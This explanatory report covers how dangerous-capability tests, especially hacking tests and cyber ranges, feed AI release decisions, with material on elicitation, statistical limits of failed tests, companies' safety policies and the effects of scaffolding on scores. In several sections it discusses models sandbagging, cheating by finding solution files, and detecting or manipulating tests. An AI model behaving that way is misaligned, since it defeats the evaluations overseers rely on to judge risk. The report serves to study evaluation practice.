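# Dangerous-capability tests in AI release decisions: how elicitation changes the result, and what has been missed

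## How a capability test can decide a release, and how it can be wrong

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into a company's network or guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. The companies that build the most capable models run these evaluations before releasing a model, and sometimes during training. Since 2023, several of them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have published rules on what they will do if a model does too well. The rules set a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer must add stronger safeguards or stop. An evaluation result is a gate when one of these rules ties it to a decision to pause, restrict or release a model.

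A capability test can be wrong in two ways. A false negative places a model below a threshold that it actually reaches, which can lead a developer to release a dangerous model. A false positive occurs when a model is judged to reach a threshold but doesn't, which costs the developer money and deprives users of a harmless product. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body, holds that missing a harmful ability is worse than running some unnecessary tests. Testers can also easily miss an ability by accident, because a model's score depends heavily on how hard they work to get a good performance out of it.

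### Ability, as distinct from behaviour

A capability evaluation for hacking measures whether a model can break into a network when testers tell it to and give it suitable tools. Testers need other methods to measure propensity, which in this case is whether the model would try to break in unasked during ordinary office work. In a safeguard test, they try to get past the refusals, filters and monitoring meant to keep users from using the capability. The best-practice guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes these three kinds of evaluation from one another and from human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without a model's help. The guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union.

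A model that refuses to write an attack scores zero on a hacking test, even though it may be able to write one. Someone who steals the model can often train the refusals away. Testers therefore prefer to measure ability with a helpful-only model, a version with its refusals reduced.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls a skill dangerous only if it weakens a real constraint on a credible route to harm. For example, a model that can write any amount of propaganda still doesn't supply an audience that trusts it. The same test score can therefore mean little for a state's hackers, who already have the skill, but a great deal for a beginner.

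### Puzzles and simulated networks

The simplest practical hacking test is the capture-the-flag task (CTF), a format borrowed from human security competitions. Ghanem (2025) described the format in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk on the work of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body. The player connects to a server that has a weakness and scores by exploiting it to find and return a hidden string, the flag. A computer can grade the task by checking whether the returned string matches the flag. Public competitions also provide a ready-made human baseline, because hundreds of people have tried the same puzzles and the organisers know how long the fastest took.

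Competitors publish their solutions, though, so a model may have seen the answers in training, which testers call contamination. Ghanem's other complaints were mostly about realism. The usual CTF involves a few Linux servers that can all reach one another, which leaves little need for patient exploration or room for false trails, and nothing monitors the network for intruders. The task ends when the model finds the string, whereas a real attacker would still have to get data out or disrupt something. Scoring is all or nothing, so a model that gets nine-tenths of the way scores zero, the same as one that never gets started, unless the testers read the logs or add checkpoints.

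A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which a model must carry out a multi-step attack. Experts build AISI's ranges from hosts, services and vulnerabilities arranged in a chain. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network, and the model has to extract sensitive data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as 32 steps grouped into 9 milestones, with credit for each milestone reached. A run may use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

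Ranges also omit parts of a real attack. Ghanem said that the first thing to check was probably whether a model can evade a monitoring system, and described plans for realistic defensive tools. About a year later, AISI's ranges still had no active defenders, no defensive tooling and no penalty for setting off an alert. They also start with the attacker already having a foothold in the network. Finishing a range therefore shows that a model can carry out a long attack on an unguarded network. Its chances against a guarded one remain unknown, and ranges tend to give false positives on that point.

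### Elicitation

Elicitation is the work testers do to get a model's best performance on a test. They can reword the prompt so that the model plans before it acts, or supply tools such as a command line or web access. They can also build a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop to act in. They can allow more attempts and keep the best one, or raise the token budget, the amount of text the model may read and write during a task. Using a helpful-only model removes most refusals. The most laborious option is further training on tasks like those in the test. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* covers several of these techniques and cites research that estimates their effect is comparable to that of five to twenty times more training compute.

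Testers need a way to tell whether a failure reflects the model's limits or a flawed test. METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published guidelines that sort failures by type. Some are spurious, such as when a bug cuts off the task instructions or the model submits an unchecked answer with most of its budget unspent. A small fix would remove the problem, so METR advises testers to make it even during the final test, or else count the run as a success. Other failures, such as wrong reasoning about a hard technical concept, have no obvious fix. For these, METR advises testers to try to improve the model's performance on a set of practice tasks, then accept whatever failures remain on the real ones. A third type falls in between and comes from habits that help on one task and hurt on another, such as checking every step so carefully that the budget runs out. METR had not confirmed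 by experiment that failures fall into these types, and called its recommendations informed guesses.

Testers can also overdo elicitation. If they adjust their prompts on the same tasks they use for the reported score, they may fit the set-up to the quirks of those tasks. The International Network's guide recommends using roughly 70 to 80 per cent of the tasks for tuning and leaving the rest untouched until the final run. It also warns that models sometimes score by cheating, for instance by finding a solution file left in the test environment.

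How much elicitation is enough depends on the danger being tested for. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, distinguishes two purposes of elicitation that call for much the same techniques. One, human-bounding elicitation, puts an upper limit on what a person could get out of the model by prompting it, building a scaffold or training it further. Judging whether the testers did enough then mainly means comparing their labour and skill with those of the likely attackers. A team of 100 full-time contractors probably outclasses the lone-wolf terrorists it stands in for, but not the whole open-source community, which may invent better scaffolds a month after release. Redwood Research suggests repeating the evaluation as techniques improve, which works as long as the model stays secure on the developer's own servers.

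Generalization-bounding elicitation aims to limit what a model might do if inputs it receives after release unlock dangerous behaviour that it never showed in testing. The difficult case is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. Hiring more contractors does not settle whether a model is doing this. Testers can train the model on the dangerous task so that poor performance lowers its reward, but Redwood Research gives two reasons why this could fall short. The model might do best with strategies that no human demonstrator would think of, so that imitating people holds it back. Or it might sandbag only on the few tasks that matter most, and those tasks may be missing from the training set. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) states formally that tests of behaviour show that a model has at least a certain ability, but give no upper bound unless the model cooperates.

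### From a threat to a decision

Using a capability test to decide a release relies on a chain of inferences, which *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) sets out along with the assumptions behind it. Testers start with a threat, a way an AI system could cause harm. If they want early warning, they name a precursor ability that should appear before the dangerous one. They design a proxy task that stands in for the ability, try to get the model to do it, and compare the score with a threshold. The developer then decides whether to go ahead.

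*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer could use test results to argue that a model does not pose a particular hacking threat. In its example, a person with no technical expertise uses a model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. Two sets of capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks stand in for this attack, one testing whether the model can help find vulnerabilities and the other whether it can help exploit them. The threshold is the performance of a "cybersecurity apprentice", a more skilled class of attacker. If the model cannot raise the non-expert to that level, the developer argues that this threat is not a concern. Developers using the template start with the easiest threats, because a model too weak for those is unlikely to manage the harder ones.

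Each link can fail in either direction.

| Step | Source of a false negative | Source of a false positive |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Testers overlook a route to harm | The route also needs something that the model cannot supply, such as materials |
| Precursor ability | The dangerous ability arrives without the precursor, or at the same moment | The precursor appears and the dangerous ability does not follow |
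| Proxy task | The model could do the real thing by a path that the task does not cover | The task is easier than the real thing, for example because nobody defends the network |
| Score | Weak elicitation, refusals, sandbagging | Memorised answers, cheating, a lucky guess |
| Threshold | The bar is too high, perhaps because testers overestimated how well unaided people do | The bar is low to leave a safety margin |
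| Decision | The result comes too late, or managers explain it away | The developer treats an uncertain result as a crossing |

Failure on a proxy task is reassuring only if a model must be able to do the proxy task to do the real one, and it is hard to be sure that no other path exists. Barnett and Thiergart think that testers could make this case for misuse by people, given enough knowledge of how attackers work. They see no way to make it for a model acting on its own, which might take a route that no human would. They make the same distinction for elicitation. Testers can give themselves an advantage over human misusers by fine-tuning the model and using versions without safety training, while the public gets only monitored access. For a model acting on its own, testers would have to come close to the true limit of its abilities, and nobody knows how to show that they have.

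Barnett and Thiergart argue that developers should publish their assumptions with a justification for each, that outside experts should review them, and that development should halt if the justifications are inadequate. They also hold that nobody can currently justify many of these assumptions, so the rule would stop a good deal of present-day work if regulators applied it as written. Goemans and colleagues ask for less. They attach to each claim the "defeaters" that could undermine it, such as the possibility that a developer under commercial pressure will pick tasks its model does badly on. They suggest conservative thresholds to allow for some of the error, and expect that even an imperfect argument of this kind will make reasoning about a release more rigorous.

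So far this treats a gate as a single test on a single day. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, modelled what happens as models improve and testers keep testing. They place danger on a single scale and give the tests a sensitivity r(u) at each level u. The estimate of a model's danger is the highest level that any test detects. If the true level has risen past a threshold y* to some higher level y, the probability that no test has yet revealed the crossing is

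P(miss) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y.

The illustrations use a scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5. If sensitivity is 0.5 throughout, the chance that the crossing is still undetected when models reach 10 is exp(−2.5), about 8 per cent. If sensitivity falls to 0.1 above level 6, perhaps because nobody had the money to build harder tests, that chance rises to exp(−0.9), about 41 per cent. It can exceed 80 per cent if the threshold lies in the badly tested region. Even when the tests catch the crossing, they may catch it late, and the estimate of danger falls further short of the truth as models outgrow the well-tested range. The numbers are invented, and the model assumes that false positives never happen. Still, it shows that a developer needs good tests above its threshold as well as below it, to reveal a crossing that earlier tests missed.

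### What ten failures prove

Suppose a model can complete a certain attack in 10 per cent of independent attempts. A team that runs only one attempt has a 90 per cent chance of missing this ability. Even if the team runs ten attempts, the probability that it sees no successes is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent.

Testers can also run the calculation backwards to find how high the true success rate could be after ten failures in ten attempts. They solve (1 − p)^10 = 0.05, which gives the success rate p at which ten straight failures would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening. The answer is about 26 per cent, so at 95 per cent confidence, ten failures are compatible with a model that succeeds one time in four. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces this kind of bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to AI testing. Lowering the limit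 to 10 per cent takes 29 straight failures. Lowering it to 1 per cent takes 299, which is a lot of runs when each may use 100 million tokens.

Low success rates matter because an attacker may be able to keep trying. At a 1 per cent success rate, a hundred independent attempts give a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. The chance is lower against a guarded network, because a failed attempt can alert the defenders and make the next one harder.

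In AISI's tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the 32-step range "The Last Ones", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. At that rate, testers with the budget for only one run would have had a 70% chance of recording a failure. Giving partial credit would have reduced the error, because the model completed an average of 22 steps across all its attempts.

Failing a capability test is usually weaker evidence than passing one. Compare a model that succeeds 10 per cent of the time with one that never can. The second is certain to fail ten times in a row, but the first has a 35 per cent chance of doing so, so ten failures shift the odds between them by less than a factor of three. One genuine success rules out the second model, though contamination or cheating can produce a false success. Kaur accounts for this by giving the procedure a probability ε of falsely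 reporting a success. A reproduced success then multiplies the odds by 1/ε, which is a factor of 100 if the false-report rate is 1 per cent.

Kaur also shows when failing a test is strong evidence that a model is below the threshold. If elicitation is so good that a model above the threshold would pass 90 per cent of the time and a model below it only 10 per cent of the time, one failure multiplies the odds that the model is below the threshold by nine, and two multiply them by 81. A failure is informative because of the gap between those two pass rates. If models below the threshold also passed 90 per cent of the time, a failure would not help testers tell which kind of model they had. Better elicitation helps to the extent that it widens the gap, and a wide gap provides evidence with less effort than a long series of weak attempts.

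This arithmetic assumes that the attempts are independent and the set-up is sound. If the scaffold lacks a tool that the attack requires, every attempt will fail for the same reason, whether there are ten or three hundred. The bound of 26 per cent applies only to the model in that scaffold with that budget, and does not cover a better-equipped attacker. Ruling out a dangerous ability means showing with enough confidence that a model is below a threshold, which takes more than a failed test. OpenAI used the phrase in this sense in 2026, when it wrote of its forthcoming model Astra that "we cannot rule out" the Critical level, the higher of the two thresholds in its rules. A developer can be unable to rule out an ability that it has never seen the model demonstrate.

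## The written rules that tie test results to decisions

In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, applying a rule it had published sixteen months earlier. The second version of the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which is still in force, lists the abilities OpenAI tests for and what it must do about a model that has them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all adopted their policies voluntarily, although California and the European Union now attach legal duties to such documents. The policies differ even on whether to set a threshold for hacking ability.

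### High and Critical at OpenAI

OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It chose them because each could plausibly lead to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model at the High level makes an existing route to such harm significantly more dangerous, while one at the Critical level opens a new route that has no ready precedent.

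For cybersecurity, a model reaches the High level if it removes the bottlenecks that stop attackers from working at a larger scale. The Critical level concerns hardened systems, which are set up to resist attack, and zero-days, which are flaws the software's maintainers don't yet know about. Each level has two conditions, and meeting either is enough.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| One way to qualify | The model automates whole operations, from start to finish, against "reasonably hardened targets" | With tools but no human help, the model finds zero-days in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and builds working exploits of every severity |
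| The alternative | The model automates the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | Given only a broad goal, the model plans and carries out a novel attack on hardened targets |
| Before release | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards to a Critical standard, which OpenAI had not yet written in 2025 |
| During development | Security controls on the model, and safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use | Safeguards whether or not OpenAI plans a release, and a halt until it has specified what would be good enough |

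OpenAI attaches no test score or list of targets to these definitions, and "many" systems could mean five or fifty. Two competent experts could watch a model break into a browser and an operating system and disagree about whether it had reached Critical, because only one of them considers those two a fair sample of the world's critical systems.

A High rating mostly restricts release. OpenAI can keep training and testing the model but cannot release it to users until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Before deploying a High model on a large scale inside the company, OpenAI must also have safeguards against misalignment, the possibility that the model acts on aims its developers did not intend. The framework describes this danger in models that combine High hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long plan without human direction. The text does not make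 clear whether the safeguards are required for every High model or only for the autonomous ones.

A Critical rating has consequences even if OpenAI never plans to release the model, because the model could attack OpenAI's own infrastructure or an insider could misuse it. As of 2025, the company had written example safeguards only for High models. Its rule for Critical models was to stop development until it had specified an adequate standard, and it expected to revise the framework before any of its models reached that level.

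Astra reached the Critical level before OpenAI had published a revised framework. OpenAI first reported its doubts on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a pause in some training and promised to "evolve" the framework. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated the model Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. It described those safeguards at some length but gave no general Critical standard to compare them with. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. OpenAI was still working on a framework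 to codify the practice.

A rule about development also requires tests during development. OpenAI promises to test a checkpoint, a saved intermediate version of a model, when its forecasts and threat models suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. If the forecasts are too low, OpenAI may not run the first full round of tests until it is preparing to deploy the model, and by then it may have been training a Critical model for weeks.

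### Who decides at OpenAI, and who can overrule

The process starts with automated tests. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI has chosen in advance as a sign that a model may have reached High or Critical. Staff collect the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee drawn from across the company. The group can decide whether the model has reached one of those levels or ask for a "deep dive", which might involve expert attackers or an outside evaluator. If the automated scores are all below their indicative thresholds, the group may end the assessment without a deep dive. Automated tests that miss a dangerous capability could therefore keep the group from ordering the deeper testing that would have revealed the mistake.

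If a model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second document, the Safeguards Report, which describes how the model could cause severe harm in the planned release and how well each protection works. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or propose other conditions, such as narrower access.

These are recommendations. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. The leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. It can decide without the group's participation, and the framework states that the group has no power to "filibuster".

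The only check outside management is OpenAI's board of directors. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course "where necessary". Not For Private Gain (2026), a group campaigning over OpenAI's corporate structure, says the committee supposedly has an effective right of approval, including the power to halt a release. The framework, however, gives the committee "visibility into processes", leaves reversals to the board and doesn't make the committee's approval a condition of release. The board can still reverse a decision if it learns of a problem after launch, but users will already have had access to the model.

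### Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 8 July 2026) has four thresholds, none of them for cyberattacks. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make known types of these weapons, and the higher one if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop new types. The third threshold covers AI systems with enough access and independence to carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. The fourth covers models that could automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of top research teams in fields such as weapons, energy and AI.

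A model could therefore be the best hacker in the world without crossing any threshold Anthropic has set for hacking. Its skill might still count towards the sabotage threshold. Anthropic can also hold a model back when no rule requires it to, as it did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of that model's hacking ability. But outsiders have no published hacking threshold they could use to check such a decision, or to notice when Anthropic decides not to hold a model back.

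For each threshold, Anthropic separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. For a model that can automate AI research, its own plan includes research projects on security, comprehensive logs of critical development work and a published Risk Report that at least one disinterested outsider reviews. The industry recommendation is much more demanding. A developer should make a strong argument that nobody, including users backed by a leading state, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. Anthropic writes of its industry recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

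Anthropic promised more in earlier versions of the policy. The original committed it to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach the next capability level before adequate protections were ready, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still promised not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. It dropped that approach in February 2026.

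Anthropic's reason for giving up its unconditional promise to pause is a collective action problem. If one careful developer pauses and the others don't, the least careful ones set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the most capable models. The argument has some force, since the public is exposed to the risk from all developers together. However, Anthropic also writes that this situation "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise before facing the dilemma, when a unilateral pause would have provided some evidence about whether competitors would follow.

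Anthropic describes the policy's current governance commitments as similar to the previous ones, which provided for a Responsible Scaling Officer. In the new Risk Reports, the company must explain whether it believes the benefits of training or deploying its models justify the risks. That judgment requires more than a test result, because Anthropic can approve a dangerous model if it thinks the benefits are large enough.

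### Google DeepMind's early warning

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The company sets an alert threshold some way below each one, because a model that falls just short of a level today might reach it before the next round of testing, through further training or a better scaffold. Reaching the alert threshold is a signal to prepare safeguards.

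Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for the lower of its levels for help with cyberattacks, but had not reached the level itself. At the time, a model reached that level if it could help enough to cut the cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more. The company said it was speeding up its work on mitigations.

A margin like this works only if models' gains between two rounds of testing are smaller than the margin. OpenAI handles the same worry differently. It writes in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document on how it complies with the law, that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This triggers the full set of safeguards earlier, whereas Google DeepMind's alert triggers preparation. If the model turns out to be harmless, OpenAI's approach leads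 to more unnecessary precautions.

### What happens when a competitor does less

OpenAI allows itself to relax its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, then judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

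The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it only requires being slightly more careful than the least careful developer. The framework also lets competitors' models influence a decision without any of these conditions applying. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other factors, the baseline risk from other companies' models, so a new model can seem to add little risk if a dangerous one is already on the market.

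Anthropic's policy instead starts from promises that the company expects to keep whatever others do, and adds commitments that apply when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are also meeting the industry recommendations. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) warns that companies which measure their risk against competitors could weaken their standards together. OpenAI's clause is more exposed to this risk because it lowers an existing requirement, while Anthropic has less to lower.

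### What the companies promise about elicitation

Most frontier AI safety policies commit developers to avoid underestimating what a model can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists full elicitation as a common feature of these policies, along with conditions for halting development and a timetable for tests.

OpenAI promises to test with the most capable system settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that almost never refuses. If it plans to release a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, its testers should also try further training, since attackers could do the same. These tests are meant to approximate what the attackers in OpenAI's threat model could get out of the system, which is the human-bounding elicitation that Redwood Research describes. For sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms,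 OpenAI promises either a method that overcomes it or a conservative estimate of how well the model would have done otherwise.

OpenAI's promise doesn't include any quantities, such as a number of attempts, a token budget or an amount of expert labour. Testers could use the best available scaffold, stop after one attempt, and still comply with the promise's wording. OpenAI regards any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what people may later get from a model. It says that it allows for this, but doesn't say by how much.

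OpenAI explains in its compliance document that some evaluations can help to rule out that a model has reached a threshold, although a good score on them doesn't establish that it has. These evaluations test abilities that a dangerous model would need but that are not dangerous enough by themselves. If a model fails them, the developer has evidence that it is safe. Once a model passes them all, the developer no longer has that evidence, but still has no proof that the model is dangerous. It then has to build harder tests or assume that the model is dangerous.

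Anthropic commits to less in advance. It says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so its recommendations ask developers for a strong argument instead of a set procedure. The company acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what a good argument looks like. It also expects that models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests, which could make a procedure fixed today become outdated.

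### An audit of the policies, and two laws

Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the published policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria, most of which come from risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent and the Canadian developer Cohere lowest with 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so an unreasonable standard doesn't fully explain the low scores.

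| Part of the audit | Median score | Score for copying the best peer on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

No company reached 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like a pause, and many left it unclear who had the final say. OpenAI's framework is clearer on this, since it names the chief executive. Independent checks were even rarer. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit, and only Anthropic described in detail a role like an executive risk officer.

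The scores measure what companies wrote down, which may be more or less than what they do. Stelling and colleagues also gave companies credit for having a commitment without grading its quality. Anthropic's leading score dates from December 2025, two months before the company replaced the policy and withdrew its unconditional promise to pause.

Vague wording matters more now that governments rely on these documents. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including from models they use only internally. A company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, so a company that promises less has fewer commitments it can break. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. An early complaint under the law concerned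 OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex.

OpenAI has designated the *Frontier Governance Framework*, rather than the *Preparedness Framework*, as its framework under SB 53. The top two of its three cyber tiers closely follow the *Preparedness Framework*'s High and Critical definitions, although it covers much smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It does not repeat the instruction to halt development at the Critical level. But it refers readers to the older framework and says the two documents together set out OpenAI's practices, so a court might treat the halt as part of it. Even so, it is far from certain that California could fine OpenAI for continuing development at that level.

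The EU's AI Act places duties directly on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Developers can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice, and must then give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. Under the Code, signatories should also use state-of-the-art elicitation and take precautions against models underperforming on tests. This goes further than SB 53, under which the quality of testing depends largely on the company's own promises.

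The Code also affects how long a test result stays valid. For models covered by the AI Act, OpenAI commits to updating its report to the authorities if it has reason to think the basis for accepting a model's risk no longer holds, for example after further training or a serious incident. It also decides every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need an update. Better scaffolds can make a model more capable without changing the model itself, but OpenAI can skip the six-month update if it judges that the model's capabilities have not materially changed. Whether it notices such a gain would depend on whether it has retested the old model with the new scaffolds.

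### Fixed numbers or expert judgement

A policy can name a test score that forces a decision, or leave the decision to experts who look at all the evidence. The main argument for naming a score is that outsiders can check whether the company acted on it. If a company promised to treat any model that completes half of a certain set of attacks as High, anybody with the results could tell whether it had kept its promise. Managers under commercial pressure would also find it harder to explain the result away. Stelling and colleagues add that explicit limits expose later weakening, because a change from 50 to 70 per cent is more visible than a new interpretation of "reasonably hardened".

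However, a fixed threshold is only as reliable as the test behind it. Astra scored 100 per cent on a public test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI was worried about contamination, so it built a new test from more recent flaws and consulted experts before settling on a rating. A rule based on the public score alone would have given the right answer here, but a model that had only memorised the solutions would also have triggered it. A fixed threshold can also miss a dangerous model that scores too low because the testers forgot to give it a tool, a mistake that an expert can spot by reading the logs.

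Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is unusually precise, but applying it still takes judgment. Anthropic considers a model to have crossed it if the model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The alternative test is whether AI progress has doubled in speed, measured against both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate of the past. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if progress normally multiplies the effective resources behind a model by 9 in a year, it would have to multiply them by about 81. Someone must still judge whether automation plausibly caused the speedup, or whether the company simply hired more people and bought more chips.

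A company can combine numerical thresholds with expert judgement, as OpenAI already does with its indicative thresholds. But the *Preparedness Framework* doesn't publish the numbers, and it lets the Safety Advisory Group use its judgement in either direction. It would be better if judgement could only add caution. A score above a published threshold would automatically bring in stronger safeguards, but a score below it would not be enough to clear the model, because experts could still decide that the test had been too weak. This would produce more false positives, and the company would need a way to retire tests that had leaked into the training data. It would also have to publish the testing effort behind each threshold, because a model that scores below 50 per cent with one attempt per task might score above it with a hundred. If the company fixed the score but not the number of attempts,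 it could still change the result by changing how many it allowed.

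## Capture-the-flag experiments: how far scores rose with more effort

In March 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of 81 hacking puzzles from a benchmark called InterCode-CTF. The puzzles come from a practice site for high-school students, so a score of about 30 per cent suggested that language models were poor hackers. That December, Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, used OpenAI's models to solve 81 of 85 puzzles from the same benchmark, or 95 per cent.

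The Palisade team put more effort into elicitation, but it also used different models, so the two scores don't show how much of the rise came from the effort. Measuring that requires running the same model in a weak set-up and a strong one, as researchers did in several experiments published in 2024. Those models are long obsolete, so their scores aren't evidence of what AI can do today, but the results still show how much the same model's score can change with the set-up.

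### Project Naptime

Meta's benchmark CyberSecEval 2 includes small programs that contain a flaw for a model to exploit. Models did badly on it, and Meta's researchers concluded that language models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, thought the tests were unrealistically hard. The model was shown a program's source code and had to answer at once, without writing out any intermediate steps.

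Glazunov and Brand built a scaffold called Naptime, which let the model reason at length, run and inspect the program, and correct near misses over up to 16 steps. They first reproduced Meta's results with Meta's prompt, then tested the same models with Naptime. The table gives average scores, from 0 to 1, for the tests on buffer overflows, a common memory flaw.

| Model | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
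|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.02 to 0.71 without any extra attempts. Twenty attempts with Meta's prompt raised it only to 0.20, and all of those successes were partial solutions worth half marks, so Glazunov and Brand expected the score to level off at about 0.50 even with more attempts. Testers who used all their runs to repeat the weak test would have concluded, with high statistical confidence, that the model could not do the task.

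The smaller models gained less, apparently because they could not reliably chain several tool calls together. They were also held back because neither Meta's prompt nor Glazunov and Brand's first version said that the model had to exploit a flaw. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence explaining the task, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score over 20 attempts rose from 0.26 to 0.72.

In Glazunov and Brand's other set of tests, the model had to make a program crash. They reported that the top score rose from 0.24 to 0.76, but not all of the rise came from elicitation. GPT-4 Turbo reached the 0.76, but it had scored only 0.16 in Meta's paper, so the 0.24 was not its earlier score. Glazunov and Brand had also improved the detection of crashes, which alone doubled GPT-4 Turbo's single-attempt score to 0.32. They then noticed that some programs had an unintended, much easier way to crash.

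With that shortcut removed and the better detector used in both set-ups, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.32 over 20 attempts with the original prompt and 0.55 with Naptime. On a single attempt, it scored 0.26 with the original prompt and 0.32 with Naptime. Gemini 1.5 Pro did slightly worse with Naptime on a single attempt, scoring 0.22 instead of 0.27. The better scaffold still helped, but much less than in the headline result, and mostly when the model could try more than once.

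### InterCode-CTF, from 30 to 95 per cent

Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues at Palisade (*Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, 2024) wanted to improve on Phuong's result, as Project Zero had improved on Meta's. They also had two earlier scores to beat. The researchers who introduced the benchmark in 2023 had reported that GPT-4 solved 40 of its 100 puzzles, and a later team had solved 72 with a scaffold built around special interactive tools.

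Those two scores were out of 100 puzzles, but Turtayev and colleagues dropped 15 that no longer worked, most because they depended on internet resources that had disappeared. GPT-4's 40 successes are 47 per cent of the remaining 85, so seven points of the apparent improvement came from removing the broken puzzles.

The original set-up gave the model ten actions per puzzle and cut off most of the output from those actions. Turtayev and colleagues gave it a fuller record of its own work, more actions, more software and a prompt to reason before each step. In their best version, a stronger model, o1-preview, drew up a plan for GPT-4o to carry out.

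| Model | Set-up | Attempts per puzzle | Solved, out of 85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | original | 1 | 40 |
| GPT-4 | original | 10 | 53 |
| GPT-4o | original | 1 | 26 |
| GPT-4o | original | 10 | 43 |
| o1-preview | original | 1 | 49 |
| GPT-4o | improved | 5 | 79 |
| GPT-4o, with plans from o1-preview | improved | 5 | 81 |
| GPT-4o-mini, with plans from o1-preview | improved | 5 | 71 |

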